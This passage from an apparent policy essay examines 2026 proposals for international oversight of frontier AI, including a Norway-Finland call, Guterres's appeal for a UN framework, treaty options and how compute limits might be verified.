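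Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The statement's wording is more modest. An institution that "enables" verification could employ inspectors, or it could only publish methods for governments to use on their own companies. The leaders didn't specify which they meant, and they didn't mention a treaty or a right of access.

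Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. It is also unclear whether states that met because a threshold was crossed would have to pause development or only talk. According to The Straits Times, the leaders did not outright call for a slowdown, so the institution might have no limit on development to verify.

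Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted the day after the call's launch that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By November more than 30 countries supported the call, according to [Re]Group Playbook. That month Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration, which refers to the call, but the United States and China did not. Google and Meta are not among the companies that signed it.

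The lack of American and Chinese signatures matters most for verification. Thirty countries could agree on testing methods and exchange incident reports without the United States or China, but they could not learn what was happening in American or Chinese data centres. Most of the thirty also have no frontier developers of their own to inspect.

### The Secretary-General's appeal

Two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked UN members to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines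 for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks.

Guterres had already welcomed the September call and its proposed institution, but the framework he described in November could be a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary principles. Its overseers might inspect companies or only review what governments choose to report. He did not specify what would happen to a government that ignored the overseers.

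A framework of principles is easier to finish in a year because it leaves the hard choices for later. It would also give inspectors little to verify. "Manage serious risks responsibly" could mean almost anything, whereas an inspector can check whether a data centre has exceeded a computing limit.

Guterres's appeal was a non-binding request, so no government has signed it. The summit's own declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments and investors to spend more on AI in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

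Governments also disagree about what kind of agreement to negotiate. [Re]Group Playbook reports that at the General Assembly in September, Britain proposed global principles, Türkiye a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention. A framework convention starts with general duties and adds stricter rules in later protocols, so it could meet Guterres's one-year deadline and still lead to stronger limits. This approach worked for the ozone layer, but governments had much less to gain from secretly breaking those rules than they would with AI.

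All 193 UN members took part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). That makes the UN a natural place to discuss a framework. But Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body usually has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement considerably so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left. A framework that every country can accept within a year is unlikely to include inspectors.

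### Objections and replies

AI may develop faster than diplomats can negotiate. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while the Uruguay Round of trade talks took 125 parties 91 months. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have been even less successful. In November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the talks require consensus and the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that governments gave themselves two more years to make proposals, which might not be binding.

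Matthias Spielkamp, head of the civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, raised a similar objection to the September call. He said a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now and hold developers liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

He is right that governments shouldn't wait, but national enforcement and a treaty can support each other. A government that already inspects its own AI companies has the legal powers and trained staff that an international agreement would need. But national enforcement can't reassure a rival, because the rival can't tell whether the enforcement is real.

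A small treaty could also be much quicker to agree. After years of unsuccessful talks about a wider ban, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the text of the 1963 test-ban treaty in less than two weeks. This was partly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to verify. Governments could begin with the largest AI training runs and leave smaller ones for later. According to Stanciuc, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's presidency of the G20, which at least includes both the United States and China.

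A small treaty would not be enough for long. As training becomes cheaper, more states and companies will be able to build the same systems. The founding members would have to bring them under the treaty or control the supply of chips, and countries that had no part in writing the rules might resist both.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the details that would prove a government's compliance could also help a competitor build a better model, and an inspector might take them back to their own country. Inspectors may be able to check a limit on computing power without seeing the model itself, since they need to know only how many chips a site has and how much training it has done. Engineers would have to develop equipment that measures this without revealing anything else, and both sides would have to trust it. Until then, secrecy is a good reason to start with a few test sites instead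 of promising inspections everywhere.

Critics can also doubt whether verification would work at all. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between major geopolitical rivals to be very difficult, but add that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The calculations above help to show how reliable verification must be. Inspectors can miss a breach for a while without making cheating worthwhile, provided retaliation still works. Occasional failures are much more dangerous if a breach brings a permanent lead, and governments then shouldn't give up their own defences because a treaty exists.

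Verification can also be too weak to be worth having. A government that relies on a treaty it can't check may slow its own AI work while a rival carries on. In that case, a narrower agreement that both sides can verify would be safer than a broad ban they can't.

An AI safety body needs the most powerful states more for some tasks than for others. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips and restrict its adversaries' access to them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the risks he describes don't stop at the coalition's borders. That is a strong objection to using such a coalition to limit frontier AI, but a much weaker one to using it for testing methods or incident reports, because members benefit from those even if China stays out.

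Governments could begin with a network and make it more formal later. The network could develop the measurements that a treaty would need, and its members would learn whose figures they can trust. But few informal bodies have gained a treaty, and those that did usually took decades. A network might also give governments an excuse to put off harder decisions.

Its founders could reduce that risk by agreeing on when to reconsider its form. For example, they could promise to open treaty negotiations after three years, or as soon as trial inspections can detect a training run of a certain size. The promise would not be legally binding, but it would be precise enough for other governments and the public to notice if the founders broke it. The United States and China would have to take part in the trials from the start, because neither is likely to trust inspection methods it has never tested on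 its own data centres.
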